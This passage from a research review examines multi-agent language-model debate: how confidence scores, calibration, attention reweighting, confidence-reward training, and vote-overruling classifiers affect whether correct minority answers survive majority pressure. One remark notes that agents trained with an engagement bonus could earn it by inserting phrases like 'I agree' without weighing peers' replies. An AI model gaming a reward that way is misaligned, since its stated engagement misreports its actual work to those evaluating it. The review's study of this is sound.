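Confidence scores improved accuracy in most rows, but calibrating them often did not improve it further. On MATH, accuracy with raw and calibrated scores was within a point for both model pairs. With Phi-4 on BIG-Bench Hard, calibrating token probabilities changed accuracy by only 0.1 points. Calibrating token probabilities raised accuracy by about three points on MMLU and five on BIGGSM with Phi-4. Histogram binning, a calibration method, had inconsistent effects. On BIGGSM, it lowered the accuracy of debates with Phi-4 from 70.8% to 67.5% when the agents stated their confidence.

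BIGGSM is also the benchmark where debate did worst compared with a single model. Phi-4 alone got 76.0%, while its best debate with GPT-4o-mini, which used temperature scaling, got 74.8%. That gap is only about five of the 400 questions, but the debate without confidence scores fell almost seven points below Phi-4 alone, much as mixed groups lost accuracy in Wynn and colleagues' experiments.

On this benchmark, calibration raised the blind win rate for token probabilities from 22.4% to 81.6%. But Phi-4 was so much better at these problems that it was the right agent in about three quarters of the disagreements. Calibration may therefore have given the group little information beyond which model to trust, and anyone who had seen the practice results could have used Phi-4 alone.

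Lin and Hooi did not test the simplest use of the confidence scores, which is to take the more confident blind answer and skip the debate. If the models' blind answers were as accurate as their answers alone, the blind win rates give a rough estimate of this rule's accuracy. On BIGGSM, it would have got about 77.5% with Phi-4, more than any of the debates. On MMLU, it would have got about 80.5%, three points less than the debate with calibrated token probabilities. Debate seems to have raised accuracy on MMLU, where the two models were nearly equal, and lowered it on BIGGSM.

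### No majority to resist

With only two debaters, the win rate shows whether the right agent is more confident than a single opponent, but not whether a lone agent with the right answer would be more confident than several agents that share a wrong one, or would hold out against them. In Koriat's experiments, people who gave an unpopular right answer tended to be less confident, which is a reason to doubt that the lone agent would be the more confident one.

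Lin and Hooi also ran debates among all three models, with 400 questions from each benchmark. Confidence scores still raised accuracy, but by less than in two-agent debates. They did not report how often an agent that disagreed with the other two was right, or how often it overruled the others because of its score.

### Confidence through attention

*DebUnc* (Yoffe, Amayuelas and Wang, 2024) used groups of three agents, all copies of one model (Mistral-7B or Llama-3-8B). They debated for three rounds, including a first round in which they answered without seeing each other's answers. An unweighted majority vote then chose the final answer, so confidence could affect only the discussion.

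DebUnc's main measure of uncertainty is entropy, averaged over all the tokens of a response. The entropy for each token is −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token it could have written. It is zero when one token has all the probability and high when the probability is spread over many. In one version of DebUnc, a script converts these values into scores from 1 to 10, scaled so that the three agents average about 5, and puts them in the prompt. The scores are relative, so three agents that are equally sure of a shared mistake all get a 5.

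The other version adjusts the model's attention instead of giving the agents a number. When a model writes a token, it assigns each earlier token an attention weight, which controls how much that token influences the next one. Yoffe and colleagues multiplied the weights on each agent's response by the inverse of that agent's uncertainty, then rescaled them to keep the total the same. If one response has half the uncertainty of another, its weights double relative to the other's. The researchers adjusted either the peers' responses alone or the agent's own response as well.

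They also simulated a perfect measure, which gives every right answer high confidence and every wrong one low confidence. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

| How confidence reached the agents | Mistral, entropy | Mistral, perfect measure | Llama, entropy | Llama, perfect measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 53 | 53 | 63 | 63 |
| Number in the prompt | 54 | 57 | 63 | 67 |
| Attention to peers | 54 | 64 | 63 | 73 |
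| Attention to peers and self | 55 | 67 | 64 | 72 |

With entropy, the gains were at most two points, about the size of the margins of error. This is largely because a right answer had lower entropy than a wrong one only about 63% of the time.

With the perfect measure, accuracy depended on how confidence was passed on. When the prompt marked every right answer with a 10 and every wrong one with a 1, accuracy rose by only four points, because the agents often did not follow the numbers. Changing the attention weights does not rely on the agents following the numbers, and it raised accuracy by 9 to 14 points. However, it would also give more weight to a wrong answer with low entropy. Attention scaling also requires access to the model's code, so it works only with open models.

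Yoffe and colleagues show one debate with the perfect confidence measure, about a heart-valve question. One agent started with the right answer, and the other two gave the same wrong answer. In the next round, one of those two switched to the right answer. The other kept its wrong answer and cited "the consensus of other agents", although its two peers had given different answers. It switched a round later, when both peers held the right answer with a score of 10. A lone correct agent can evidently win if its confidence score is always right, but even then the last agent switched only after it was in the minority itself.

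### Keeping the blind answer unless confidence rises

In *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026) use both blind and post-debate confidence. They tested 30 pairs of open models (3 to 32 billion parameters) that exchanged reasoning once.

Each agent keeps its blind answer unless its confidence, measured in log-odds, has risen by more than a threshold fitted on practice questions. An agent that gives in without becoming surer therefore returns to its blind answer. The method then combines the two agents' answers. If they agree, it adds their log-odds, as in the rule for weighted votes. If they disagree, it chooses the more confident answer and uses the difference in log-odds as the confidence of the result.

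To allow for agents that are not independent, Elahi and colleagues multiply the result by a discount fitted on practice questions. The fitted discount was below 1 in 118 of 120 settings, with a median of 0.65. If two agents agree at 80% confidence each, their combined confidence is 94% without a discount and 86% with the median discount. With two agents, the discount changes the reported confidence but not the answer. In a larger group, discounting only the agents that had repeated one another could also change the answer.

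The next table shows how many points of F1, a measure of correct classification, each method gains or loses relative to the better model alone. Confidence is based on token probabilities. The second row applies ConfMAD's final rule to debates in which the agents saw no scores, so it tests only that rule.

| Method | Yes-or-no questions | Stance detection (VAST) | Stance detection (EZStance) | Hate speech | MMLU |
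|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate on every question | −4.8 | −6.0 | −8.2 | −3.3 | +4.4 |
| Same debate, more confident agent decides | −5.1 | −6.1 | −7.9 | −3.4 | +4.1 |
| Debate only if the blind answers differ | −0.2 | −2.2 | −0.6 | +4.8 | +3.1 |
| Threshold and combined log-odds | −0.1 | +0.4 | −0.3 | +1.6 | +1.9 |

Letting the more confident agent decide after a debate made almost no difference, which is consistent with ConfMAD, where the same step seems to have added half a point. The threshold avoided most of the losses from debate on the first four benchmarks, but it also lost more than half of the gain on MMLU, presumably because it kept wrong blind answers as well as right ones.

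The method's clearer benefit is that it is better at flagging likely mistakes. If a user discards the least confident answers first, the remaining ones are more accurate than with the other debate methods. Much of that benefit may not require a debate. In one comparison by Elahi and colleagues, the full method beat a version that combined only the blind answers by a median of 0.08 points with token probabilities, which was not statistically significant, and by 0.45 points with stated confidence. They describe the blind-only version as substantially worse, which doesn't match these figures.

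### The critic's lower confidence

Comparing two agents' confidence scores is harder when the agents have different jobs. In *The Confident Liar*, one copy of GPT-4o-mini (the proposer) argued for how an essay should be scored, and another copy (the critic) challenged the argument. Through the middle of the responses, the proposer's token probabilities were about 0.05 higher than the critic's, perhaps because supporting a position is more predictable than looking for flaws in it. A scheme that compared these raw probabilities would favour the proposer even when the critic was right. A lone objector in a debate is often in the critic's position, so it could be at the same disadvantage.

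The first agent's token probabilities also had a higher average correlation with another model's ratings of its reasoning (0.335, compared with 0.177 for the critic). Both figures are probably too high, because the researchers tried many ways of summarising the probabilities and reported the strongest correlation. The ratings measure the quality of the reasoning, not whether the final essay score was right. The researchers plan to repeat the test on maths and factual questions, where they could check the answers.

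## Training agents to state and use confidence

ConfMAD corrects an agent's confidence scores after the agent has stated them. Zhu and colleagues train the agents themselves, both to state scores that match their accuracy and to make use of the scores they read. Their case for doing so rests on a mathematical result by Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, which implies that identical agents who merely count one another's answers can't expect to become more accurate by debating. (Hyeong Kyu Choi's team is not the one that simulated the policy debates.)

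### Agents that only count answers

In the model, each agent holds a count for every possible answer and gives each answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the total count. All agents begin with the same counts, as copies of one language model would. After each round, every agent adds one to an answer's count for each agent that gave it, regardless of any arguments.

Suppose an agent has two counts for the right answer and three for the wrong one, so that it answers correctly 40% of the time. It then hears one answer from an identical copy. With probability 0.4 the copy is right, and the agent's share for the right answer rises to 3 out of 6, or 0.500. With probability 0.6 the copy is wrong, and the share falls to 2 out of 6, or 0.333. The expected share afterwards is

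0.4 × 0.500 + 0.6 × 0.333 = 0.400.

The agent's belief moves up or down, but on average it stays where it began. This is true for any number of answers and in every later round, so the belief is a martingale.

The proof requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it reads. This holds for identical agents who all read one another, but can fail when agents are arranged in a ring or line and read only their neighbours. When the agents differ, Choi and colleagues show that the group's pooled belief still does not change on average if everyone reads everyone and all agents begin with the same total number of counts.

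Debate can change the accuracy of a majority vote even when the agents' average accuracy stays the same. For example, if five agents choose between two options, and each starts with three counts for the right answer and two for the wrong one, each is right 60% of the time. A majority vote taken before they see each other's answers is right 68.3% of the time. After all five have read all five answers, each is still right 60% of the time on average, but the vote is right only 66.7% of the time. The agents are now wrong together more often because they have all read the same answers. If each agent instead starts at 40%, the vote's accuracy rises from 31.7% to 33.3%.

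### Debate against the vote

Choi and colleagues ran five copies of Qwen2.5-7B, and then five of Llama-3.1-8B, on seven benchmarks. The table gives accuracy averaged over the benchmarks.

| Model | Single agent | Blind majority vote | Debate, 2 rounds | Debate, 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.3% | 67.6% |

Debate did win on some benchmarks. On CommonsenseQA, for example, two rounds among the Qwen agents reached 85.7% and the vote 83.0%.

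Some of the advantage that earlier work reported for debate may come from how a script extracted the answers. When Choi and colleagues extracted answers to grade-school maths problems the way Du and colleagues had, debate scored 75.3% and the vote scored 67.0%. When they told the agents to write the final answer in a fixed format, which the script rarely misread, the vote scored 94.0% and debate scored 88.7%.

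They also tested the prediction that the average agent's accuracy stays level, and describe the curves as essentially flat. Most are, but on formal logic Qwen's average fell from 49.4% to 40.5% over five rounds. The curves also leave out the first exchange, because the published values start at round 1 and the blind answers are round 0. On arithmetic, a single Qwen agent got 81.4%, while the average agent in round 1 got 54.0%. On the grade-school problems, the figures were 87.1% and 77.4%. Agents that only counted answers would not have lost this much accuracy, so the model behind the prediction seems to miss something that real agents do when they first read one another's answers.

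If neutral updating can't help, a debate needs some bias towards right answers. Choi and colleagues first tested a rule that requires the answer key, in which an agent that gives the right answer keeps it for the rest of the debate. After five rounds, this raised Qwen's average accuracy from about 71% to 82.9%. They also tested two rules that need no answer key. In one, an agent keeps its answer if it matches the majority, and in the other, it copies the majority's answer 30% of the time. These reached 75.2% and 75.8%, below the 76.9% that the blind vote achieves without debate. Both rules strengthen whichever majority exists, so neither could have protected a correct minority.

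A 2025 proof by Hu and colleagues seems to contradict the no-drift result. According to *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026), it shows that a single response that fits the truth better than any alternative raises expected accuracy in the next round, and that debate can then beat the vote. Yoa and colleagues reconcile the two results through the symmetry condition: Choi and colleagues' model gives right and wrong answers the same weight, while Hu and colleagues' model treats a response as evidence, which may be stronger for the truth. In Yoa and colleagues' own system, one leader answers first and consults peers, one at a time, only if the token probabilities in its answer indicate uncertainty. This saves a lot of computation, but the leader doesn't consult peers when it is confidently wrong.

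### Giving confident answers more weight

Zhu and colleagues change one thing in the counting model. Each answer now comes with a confidence, and the reader adds that confidence to the answer's count instead of adding 1. In the earlier example, the agent starts at 0.400 and hears one answer.

| Weight of a right answer | Weight of a wrong answer | Belief after hearing a right answer | Belief after hearing a wrong answer | Expected belief |
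|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.400 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.538 | 0.333 | 0.415 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.500 | 0.308 | 0.385 |

Zhu and colleagues prove that when identical agents all read one another, the expected belief in the right answer rises from round to round if right answers tend to come with more confidence. By the same arithmetic, debate makes the agents worse if wrong answers come with more confidence.

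### Whether the condition must hold on every question

In the main text, Zhu and colleagues require that more confident answers be, "on average, more likely to be correct". The proof in their appendix relies on a stronger condition, which must hold for every agent in every round, given the history of that debate. Because each debate concerns one question, an agent must state at least as much confidence when it happens to answer that question correctly as when it happens to answer it wrongly. A positive relation between confidence and correctness over a whole benchmark doesn't guarantee this.

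The gap matters most where the agents share an error. Suppose agents are right 80% of the time on each of 80 ordinary questions and 20% of the time on each of 20 misleading ones, like the concert problem. Suppose they also state high confidence (weight 1.5) whenever they give the popular answer and low confidence (weight 1) otherwise, as Koriat's subjects tended to do. Over all 100 questions, the confident answers are right 80% of the time and the unconfident ones 20% of the time, which is an excellent confidence signal by any ordinary measure. An agent that starts with five counts and hears one answer moves as follows.

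| Questions | Belief in the right answer before | Expected belief after |
|---|---|---|
| 80 ordinary | 0.800 | 0.810 |
| 20 misleading | 0.200 | 0.190 |

Average belief rises, from 0.680 to 0.686, even though weighting pushes the group further towards the error on the misleading questions.

Confidence can also be informative without moving the group. An agent might state 9 out of 10 on easy questions and 4 on hard ones, whatever answer it gives. Its scores would distinguish questions it usually gets right from those it usually gets wrong, but every answer to a given question would have the same weight, and the expected belief would not change.

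A smaller problem is that one step of the proof by Zhu and colleagues treats the average of a ratio as the ratio of two averages, and these generally differ. For example, if wrong answers always have weight 0.5 and right answers have weight 0.02 or 1.00 equally often, right answers have the higher average weight, 0.51, as the condition requires. Yet the expected belief of the agent at 0.400 falls slightly, to 0.399, after it hears one answer. The theorem is therefore not quite true as stated, though it fails only when confidence is very erratic.

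Zhu and colleagues list confidence that doesn't track correctness as a limitation, and they note that the counting model ignores position effects and an agent's own further reasoning. The theorem still explains why they put so much effort into the confidence scores, since the outcome depends on which answers get high scores.

### Two rewards

The training has two stages. In the first, the model learns to state a confidence from 0 to 10 with its own answer. Zhu and colleagues begin with a little supervised training on 5,000 questions. The target scores come from self-consistency, which is how often the model gives the same answer over many tries, so on the concert question 38 would get a higher target than 40.

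Reinforcement learning follows, on 10,000 questions with known answers. The reward for an answer is proportional to

*z* log(*w*) + (1 − *z*) log(1 − *w*),

where *w* is the stated confidence, converted to a number between 0 and 1, and *z* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer at 0.9 costs the model 0.11 and a wrong one costs it 2.30. A model that is right 60% of the time loses 0.98 on average if it always states 0.9, and 0.67 if it states 0.6. No other number does better than 0.6, so honest reporting is the best policy.

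Zhu and colleagues first sampled questions evenly from their training sets, but the model answered so many correctly with a confidence of 10 that there was little left to learn from. Training worked better on questions that the model got right about half the time.

On hard questions, the trained scores separated right answers from wrong ones clearly better than the original scores did. The AUC rose from 0.576 to 0.754 for Qwen and from 0.644 to 0.763 for Llama, while accuracy rose by only about one point. But the theorem requires that, on a single misleading question, the copy that gets it right be more confident than the copies that get it wrong. The AUC doesn't measure this because it compares answers to different questions. ConfMAD's win rates did compare agents on the same question, though only two at a time.

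In the second stage, the model learns to revise its answer and its score after reading its peers' replies. A right answer earns 10 points, a badly formatted reply loses 30, and the confidence reward has a scale of 3. During this stage, the agents stopped discussing their peers and wrote only a final answer. Zhu and colleagues then added an engagement bonus of 5 points for phrases such as "I agree", "but I think" and "skeptical". An agent can earn that bonus without considering what its peers wrote.

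No part of the reward depends on whether an agent gave more weight to confident peers, so the agent would learn to do so only if it led to more right answers. Zhu and colleagues print one debate step, in which the question was which phase the Moon is in if it sets at noon. Two agents said waning crescent, with confidences of 2 and 3, and two said full, both with 3. One gave the correct answer, third quarter, with a confidence of 2. One of the agents that had said full switched to third quarter because it found the lone agent's reasoning the strongest, even though full had the highest total confidence, with 6 against 5 for waning crescent and 2 for third quarter. The agent then stated a confidence of 8, although its explanation still contained the claim that a Moon setting at noon "must be fully illuminated".

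### Accuracy with and without the confidence reward

Zhu and colleagues compared a majority vote with trained debate among five agents over five rounds. On grade-school maths, Qwen's accuracy was 90.8% with the vote and 91.0% with debate. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, it rose from 88.0% with the vote to 91.1% with debate. Llama's accuracy on GPQA rose from 29.0% to 35.2%. Training used neither ARC-Challenge nor GPQA.

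The next table gives the differences in percentage points. The first pair of columns compares the trained debate with the vote. The second pair isolates the effect of the confidence reward by comparing a debate trained with it to one trained with only the reward for right answers. Both debates began from deliberately varied answers.

| Benchmark | Qwen, over the vote | Llama, over the vote | Qwen, from the confidence reward | Llama, from the confidence reward |
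|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | +0.2 | +1.2 | +3.9 | −0.1 |
| CommonsenseQA | +0.2 | +1.6 | +5.2 | +0.5 |
| HellaSwag | +2.0 | −0.1 | +0.4 | +1.1 |
| MMLU, formal logic | +3.9 | +1.6 | +1.6 | +0.4 |
| MMLU, professional medicine | +1.2 | +0.9 | +2.0 | +4.5 |
| MMLU, all subjects | +0.5 | +0.9 | +1.7 | +1.3 |
| GPQA | +1.5 | +6.2 | +0.8 | +0.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | +3.1 | +5.0 | +0.1 | +2.2 |

Debate among the trained agents beat the vote in 15 of 16 comparisons, a better record than most debate schemes have. Many of the margins are small, however. Formal logic has only 126 questions, so Qwen's 3.9-point gain there amounts to about five more correct answers.

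The confidence reward also helped in 15 of 16 comparisons, but it explains little of the largest gain. On GPQA, Llama reached 35.0% after training without the confidence reward and 35.2% with it, so most of the improvement over the vote's 29.0% came from elsewhere, perhaps from learning to revise answers well. Zhu and colleagues also write that confidence training beats plain aggregation on every dataset even without varied starting answers, but without them Llama scored lower than plain aggregation on GSM8K (88.2% against 89.1%) and CommonsenseQA (73.4% against 74.7%).

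The vote was at a disadvantage because its agents had no training on the benchmarks and it used only 5 calls to the model, against the debate's 25. Zhu and colleagues report no vote among trained agents. In *Beyond Solo and Consistency*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write that existing debate methods fail to beat strong single agents, or votes over repeated samples, under the same strict resource limit. They claim that their own method, which prunes the debate, is the first to beat such votes consistently. Caiqi Zhang is an author of both papers.

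Zhu and colleagues published their results in July 2026 but used two small models from 2024. Their experiments don't show whether the training would help a current model as much, since it may already state better confidence scores or lose fewer right answers in debate.

### Starting with different answers

Zhu and colleagues also propose starting debates with more varied answers. Instead of asking five agents once each, they draw ten answers and pick five that include as many different answers as possible. This raised the share of debates with at least one correct starting answer from 79.2% to 91.0% for Qwen, and from 74.2% to 90.3% for Llama. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, did not have this effect. It mostly led Qwen to word the same answer differently, sometimes in Chinese or Korean.

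Starting with a correct answer in the group helps less than these figures suggest. In Hao and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o agents with one correct peer among four ended up right only 14% of the time. Picking varied answers also loses information about how common each answer was. If eight of the ten draws give the right answer, 40, and the other two give different wrong answers, the five chosen will be three 40s and both wrong answers, so the right answer's share falls from 80% to 60%. Zhu and colleagues prove that varied starting answers help, but their proof assumes that the chance of success never falls as the number of distinct answers grows, which is doubtful on easy questions.

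Without any training, varied starting answers beat the vote in 11 of 16 comparisons, but they lost about two points on MMLU as a whole with both models. Adding them to the trained debate lowered accuracy on ARC-Challenge from 91.1% to 89.0% for Qwen and from 88.2% to 85.4% for Llama. In ordinary debates, the number of distinct starting answers correlated only weakly with the gain from debating (0.070 and 0.019), though with 26,624 debates both correlations were statistically significant.

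Choi and colleagues tried to get variety by assigning the agents roles, such as doctor, psychologist and programmer. On professional medicine questions, two rounds of debate among these agents reached 84.2% accuracy, compared with 82.4% for the vote. On grade-school maths, debate with assigned roles scored 13 points lower than the vote.

### How a majority's pull grows with its size

Estornell and Liu (2024) proposed an alternative to modeling debate by counting. In their model, every question has a hidden "concept" behind it, and an agent treats each peer's response as evidence about which concept is the true one. *Remember and Reweight* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) builds on this model and restates its main results.

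In this model, each response multiplies the odds, as in the four-against-one example. Suppose a wrong answer is less likely under the true concept than under a mistaken one, and let *r* < 1 be the ratio of the first probability to the second. Each peer that gives the wrong answer multiplies the odds in favour of the true concept by *r*, so *m* such peers multiply them by *r*ᵐ. The majority's influence therefore grows exponentially with its size, and a large enough majority overwhelms any initial belief. Estornell and Liu assume that the responses are independent once the concept is fixed, so five copies repeating one mistake count as five pieces of evidence.

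Confidence weights act as exponents on *r*. If all *m* members of the majority have weight α, together they multiply the odds by *r* to the power α*m*, the same as α*m* agents with weight 1. In the next table, an agent starts out 80% sure of the right answer (odds of 4 to 1) and meets four peers who share a wrong one. A peer with weight 1 halves the odds (*r* = 0.5).

| Weight α on the majority | Four peers act like | Odds for the right answer | Belief in the right answer |
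|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 4 | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| 1.5 | 6 | 1 to 16 | 6% |

Jin and colleagues state their result only for weights between 0 and 1, and present it as protection against a majority that shares a misconception. But their scheme also allows weights above 1, and the same formula can then make four mistaken peers as persuasive as six. Weighting therefore protects the agent only if something has already identified the majority as unreliable.

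### Weights from past debates

Jin and colleagues get their weights from a memory of earlier debates with known outcomes. Before each round, an agent retrieves past cases that resemble the current state of the debate. It then scores each peer by the share of those cases in which the peer was right, weighting each case by how similar the peer's response in it is to the peer's current response. If the similarities are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and the peer was right only in the first case, its score is 0.9 / 2.3, or 0.39.

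A score above 0.5 should mean a weight above 1, but users of a closed model can't edit how it weighs evidence. The system instead attaches a note to the peer's response, marking it as high confidence if the score is above 0.55 and low confidence if it is below 0.45. The note doesn't guarantee that the agent will discount that peer by anything close to α.

When the agents are split, the retrieval rule favours similar cases that ended well. When most agree, it gives more weight to varied cases, in the hope that some will show a majority that was wrong. At test time the debate stops as soon as all three agents agree, so the rule can't help them correct a unanimous error.

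Jin and colleagues compared the full system with a nine-answer vote and with standard debate, using three agents, three rounds and four benchmarks. The table gives average accuracy.

| Model | Vote over nine answers | Standard debate | Confidence notes only | Memory only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.3% | 57.1% | 57.6% | 58.5% | 60.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.6% | 77.1% | 78.2% | 76.8% | 78.0% |
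| Gemma-3-4B | 47.6% | 48.4% | 48.4% | 47.9% | 50.5% |

The notes alone added between zero and about one point. The full system improved two larger models, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o-mini, by 1.5 and 1.3 points over standard debate.

The improvement was larger on questions where most agents started out wrong. On the economics questions of this kind, Qwen2.5-7B got 17.65% right with standard debate and 29.41% with the full system. Some of this gain may be luck, because Jin and colleagues selected the questions using the blind answers from standard debate. If the full system drew fresh blind answers, most of its agents would have started out right on some of these questions.

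With the confidence notes, agents changed from right to wrong answers less often in nine of twelve combinations of model and benchmark. For Qwen2.5-7B in engineering, the rate of these harmful changes fell from 41.0% to 25.5%, but for Qwen3-8B on TruthfulQA it rose from 22.2% to 29.4%. Agents also corrected their errors more often in nine of the twelve combinations. The largest fall in harmful changes was for Qwen3-8B in economics, from 33.3% to 7.7%, but the full system still got fewer than one in ten of those questions right because few agents had the right answer to begin with.

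## Resisting, overruling or withholding the majority answer

Jin and colleagues attached notes to each peer's response and let the agents decide how much weight to give them. Other systems intervene more directly by overturning the majority after the last vote, controlling which agents read one another, handing doubtful questions to a person, or skipping the debate. Each needs some sign that an answer may be wrong, and some use a sign other than the agents' confidence.

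### Overruling the vote

When a three-agent debate ends two against one and the lone agent is right, the group can answer correctly only by overruling its own vote. Minority Sentinel is a classifier that He trained to decide when to do so. The debaters were GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, each with its own persona. GPT-4o-mini, for example, played a "Rigorous Auditor" told to resist conformity. After a blind round, the agents debated for two rounds, in which each had to state whether it had changed its answer and why.

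The three agents split two against one on 686 of 1,754 questions from six benchmarks, and the lone agent was right in 175 of these splits. The majority vote got 74.3% of all questions right, and a rule that overruled it only when the lone agent was right would have reached 84.3%. Correct minorities may be rarer in ordinary use, because the vote did unusually badly here. It scored 70.8% on GSM8K, where three GPT-4o-mini agents got about 94% in Wynn and colleagues' experiments.

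On questions with two options, overruling the majority, as ReConcile's weighted vote can, raises accuracy only if it is right in more than half of the cases where it happens. Always siding with the lone agent would be right in a quarter of the splits and, by He's count, would lower accuracy by 19 points.

The classifier uses 22 features of each debate. Ten describe how the agents argued, such as how many endorsements each side's reasoning received and whether the lone agent held its position throughout. Four describe the votes. The other eight come from GPT-4o, which is given the debate but not the right answer, scores each side's reasoning from 1 to 5, and records details such as whether the lone agent found an error in the majority's argument. The classifier combines many small decision trees to estimate the probability that the lone agent is right, and the system overrules the vote only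 if that probability is above a cutoff. Each benchmark had its own cutoff, chosen to maximize the gain while overturning at most 5% of correct majorities.

| Benchmark | Splits | Correct minorities | Right overrulings | Wrong overrulings | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 76 | 16 | 11 | 0 | +8.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 33 | 14 | 5 | 0 | +5.2 |
| TruthfulQA | 76 | 21 | 3 | 0 | +1.4 |
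| MMLU, science and maths | 236 | 49 | 16 | 7 | +1.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 115 | 54 | 3 | 2 | +0.4 |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 150 | 21 | 1 | 0 | +0.3 |
| All | 686 | 175 | 39 | 9 | +1.7 |

The classifier overruled the majority only 48 times. It was right in 81.2% of those cases but left 136 of the 175 correct minorities outvoted. It did best on grade-school maths, where a lone agent can point to a specific arithmetic slip. On CommonsenseQA, the lone agent was right in nearly half of the splits, but the classifier sided with only three of the 54 correct minorities.

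For comparison, GPT-4o read the complete log of each split and ruled on it directly. It overruled the majority 164 times and was right 70 times (42.7%), well above the 25.5% that blind overruling would achieve. It also recovered almost twice as many correct minority answers as the classifier did. But most of its overrulings were wrong, and accuracy fell by 1.37 points.

He attributes the judge's failure to blind spots that GPT-4o shares with the debaters. Another explanation is that the classifier was more cautious. With a single cutoff for all six benchmarks, the classifier raised accuracy only if the cutoff was at least 0.61. The judge had no cutoff, and it might have done better if it had overruled the majority only when its confidence was very high.

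The figures may also overstate the judge's loss, because they count an overruling as a loss whenever the lone agent was wrong. On a question with more than two options, the majority may have been wrong too, and overruling it then does not lower accuracy. Such cases probably exist, because if the majority had been right in all 511 splits where the lone agent was wrong, the votes that did not end two against one would have been right only 74% of the time, no more often than the split ones. If the majority was also wrong in more than 24 of the judge's 94 wrong overrulings, the judge raised accuracy.

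### What the classifier relied on

The three features the trees used most often were the number of endorsements for the majority, the number for the lone agent, and the difference between the two. A majority was more suspect when the lone agent's reasoning had nearly as much support. Without the ten features describing the debate, the classifier wrongly overruled the majority 15 times instead of 9 and gained only 1.1 points. Without GPT-4o's assessments, it gained 1.4 points.

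None of the 22 features is an agent's confidence, whether stated or computed from token probabilities. The closest is the difference between GPT-4o's scores for the two sides' reasoning. Used alone, that feature led to the majority being overruled ten times, seven of them correctly. A group can therefore recover some correct minority answers without measuring any agent's confidence, though the experiment can't show whether using confidence would have recovered more.

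A wrong agent can also behave like a correct minority. In six of the nine wrong overrulings, the majority was right and had argued reasonably, but the lone agent showed the same signs as a correct minority, such as holding its position and bringing in apparently independent arguments. GPT-4o-mini was the lone agent in six of the nine overrulings. Its prompt instructed it to resist conformity, so its persistence was weak evidence that it was right.

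The gains on all six benchmarks are weaker evidence than they seem. The classifier had not trained on any of the test questions, but He chose the cutoffs using the same predictions that produced the results. Because a very high cutoff overrules almost nothing, a cutoff chosen this way could hardly lose accuracy on any benchmark. The best single cutoff for all six gained 1.1 points, and setting even that one requires a few hundred split debates with known answers.

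### Choosing whom each agent reads

Minority Sentinel corrects a debate's result without changing the debate itself. *Group Perspective Matters* (Hao Wu, Song and colleagues, 2026; not the Wu team that ran the logic puzzles) introduces DEAR, a system meant to keep correct agents from giving in during the debate. DEAR leaves the language models unchanged and adds two small controllers, which learn by reinforcement learning. Between rounds, the first controller decides which peers' responses each agent will see. The second sets how random each agent's next response will be, by changing its temperature and a related setting. The controllers earn a reward only if the group's final answer is right.

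A separate program turns each agent's conclusion and reasoning into lists of numbers and scores how similar each pair of agents is, from 0 to 1, so neither controller reads the arguments. DEAR then converts the similarities into a tendency to consult each peer and a remaining uncertainty. If one of three agents has a similarity of 0.9 to one peer and 0.5 to the other, DEAR adds the number of agents to these similarities to get 4.4. It then divides each similarity by that total, which gives tendencies of 0.9/4.4 = 0.20 and 0.5/4.4 = 0.11. The uncertainty is the number of agents divided by the same total, 3/4.4 = 0.68.

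In one printed debate, the agents had to find the number of loops in a physics diagram from a formula with the factor 1/(4π)⁶. Each loop contributes 1/(4π)², so the answer is three. One agent said three, and the other two said six because they mistook the exponent for the number of loops. The first controller hid both peers' responses from the lone agent, which reworked the problem at a temperature of 0.10. The other two read everyone's responses at temperatures of 0.75 and 0.70. One of them corrected itself in that round and the other in the next.

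Wu and colleagues measure conformity with two rates. The harmful rate is the share of correct minority agents that switch to a wrong majority's answer in the next round, and the beneficial rate is the share of wrong minority agents that switch to a correct majority's answer. The table compares these rates, in percentages, for DEAR, plain debate and CortexDebate, an earlier system that uses the agents' confidence to decide which responses to pass on. All three used copies of Qwen3-8B.

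| Benchmark | Method | Harmful rate | Beneficial rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Plain debate | 43.3 | 65.2 | 93.5 |
| GSM8K | CortexDebate | 19.2 | 69.7 | 94.0 |
| GSM8K | DEAR | 12.5 | 84.2 | 94.0 |
| MATH-500 | Plain debate | 51.4 | 73.9 | 76.3 |
| MATH-500 | CortexDebate | 23.3 | 59.6 | 69.3 |
| MATH-500 | DEAR | 18.3 | 82.5 | 85.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | Plain debate | 22.5 | 74.5 | 90.0 |
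| ARC-Challenge | CortexDebate | 16.7 | 83.3 | 91.8 |
| ARC-Challenge | DEAR | 14.2 | 94.5 | 93.3 |
| TruthfulQA | Plain debate | 41.7 | 79.3 | 68.8 |
| TruthfulQA | CortexDebate | 20.8 | 68.3 | 70.8 |
| TruthfulQA | DEAR | 18.3 | 86.7 | 80.8 |

### Why both rates matter

A low harmful rate is weak evidence by itself that a method helps, because measures that protect right answers often block corrections too, as Hussain and Nielbo found with scripted peers. On MATH-500, for example, CortexDebate more than halved the harmful rate, but the beneficial rate fell by 14 points and accuracy by seven.

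If the lone agent is right in 25 of 100 splits and wrong in the other 75, plain debate at the MATH-500 rates would lose 13 of the right answers and correct 55 of the wrong ones. CortexDebate would lose 6 right answers and correct 45 wrong ones.

DEAR improved both rates on all four benchmarks, so it did more than make agents keep their answers. It is unclear how, because the similarity scores can look the same whether a lone agent is right and the other two share a mistake, or the lone agent is wrong and the other two are right. Perhaps an isolated agent that tries the question again tends to return to a right answer more reliably than to a wrong one, but the paper doesn't test this.

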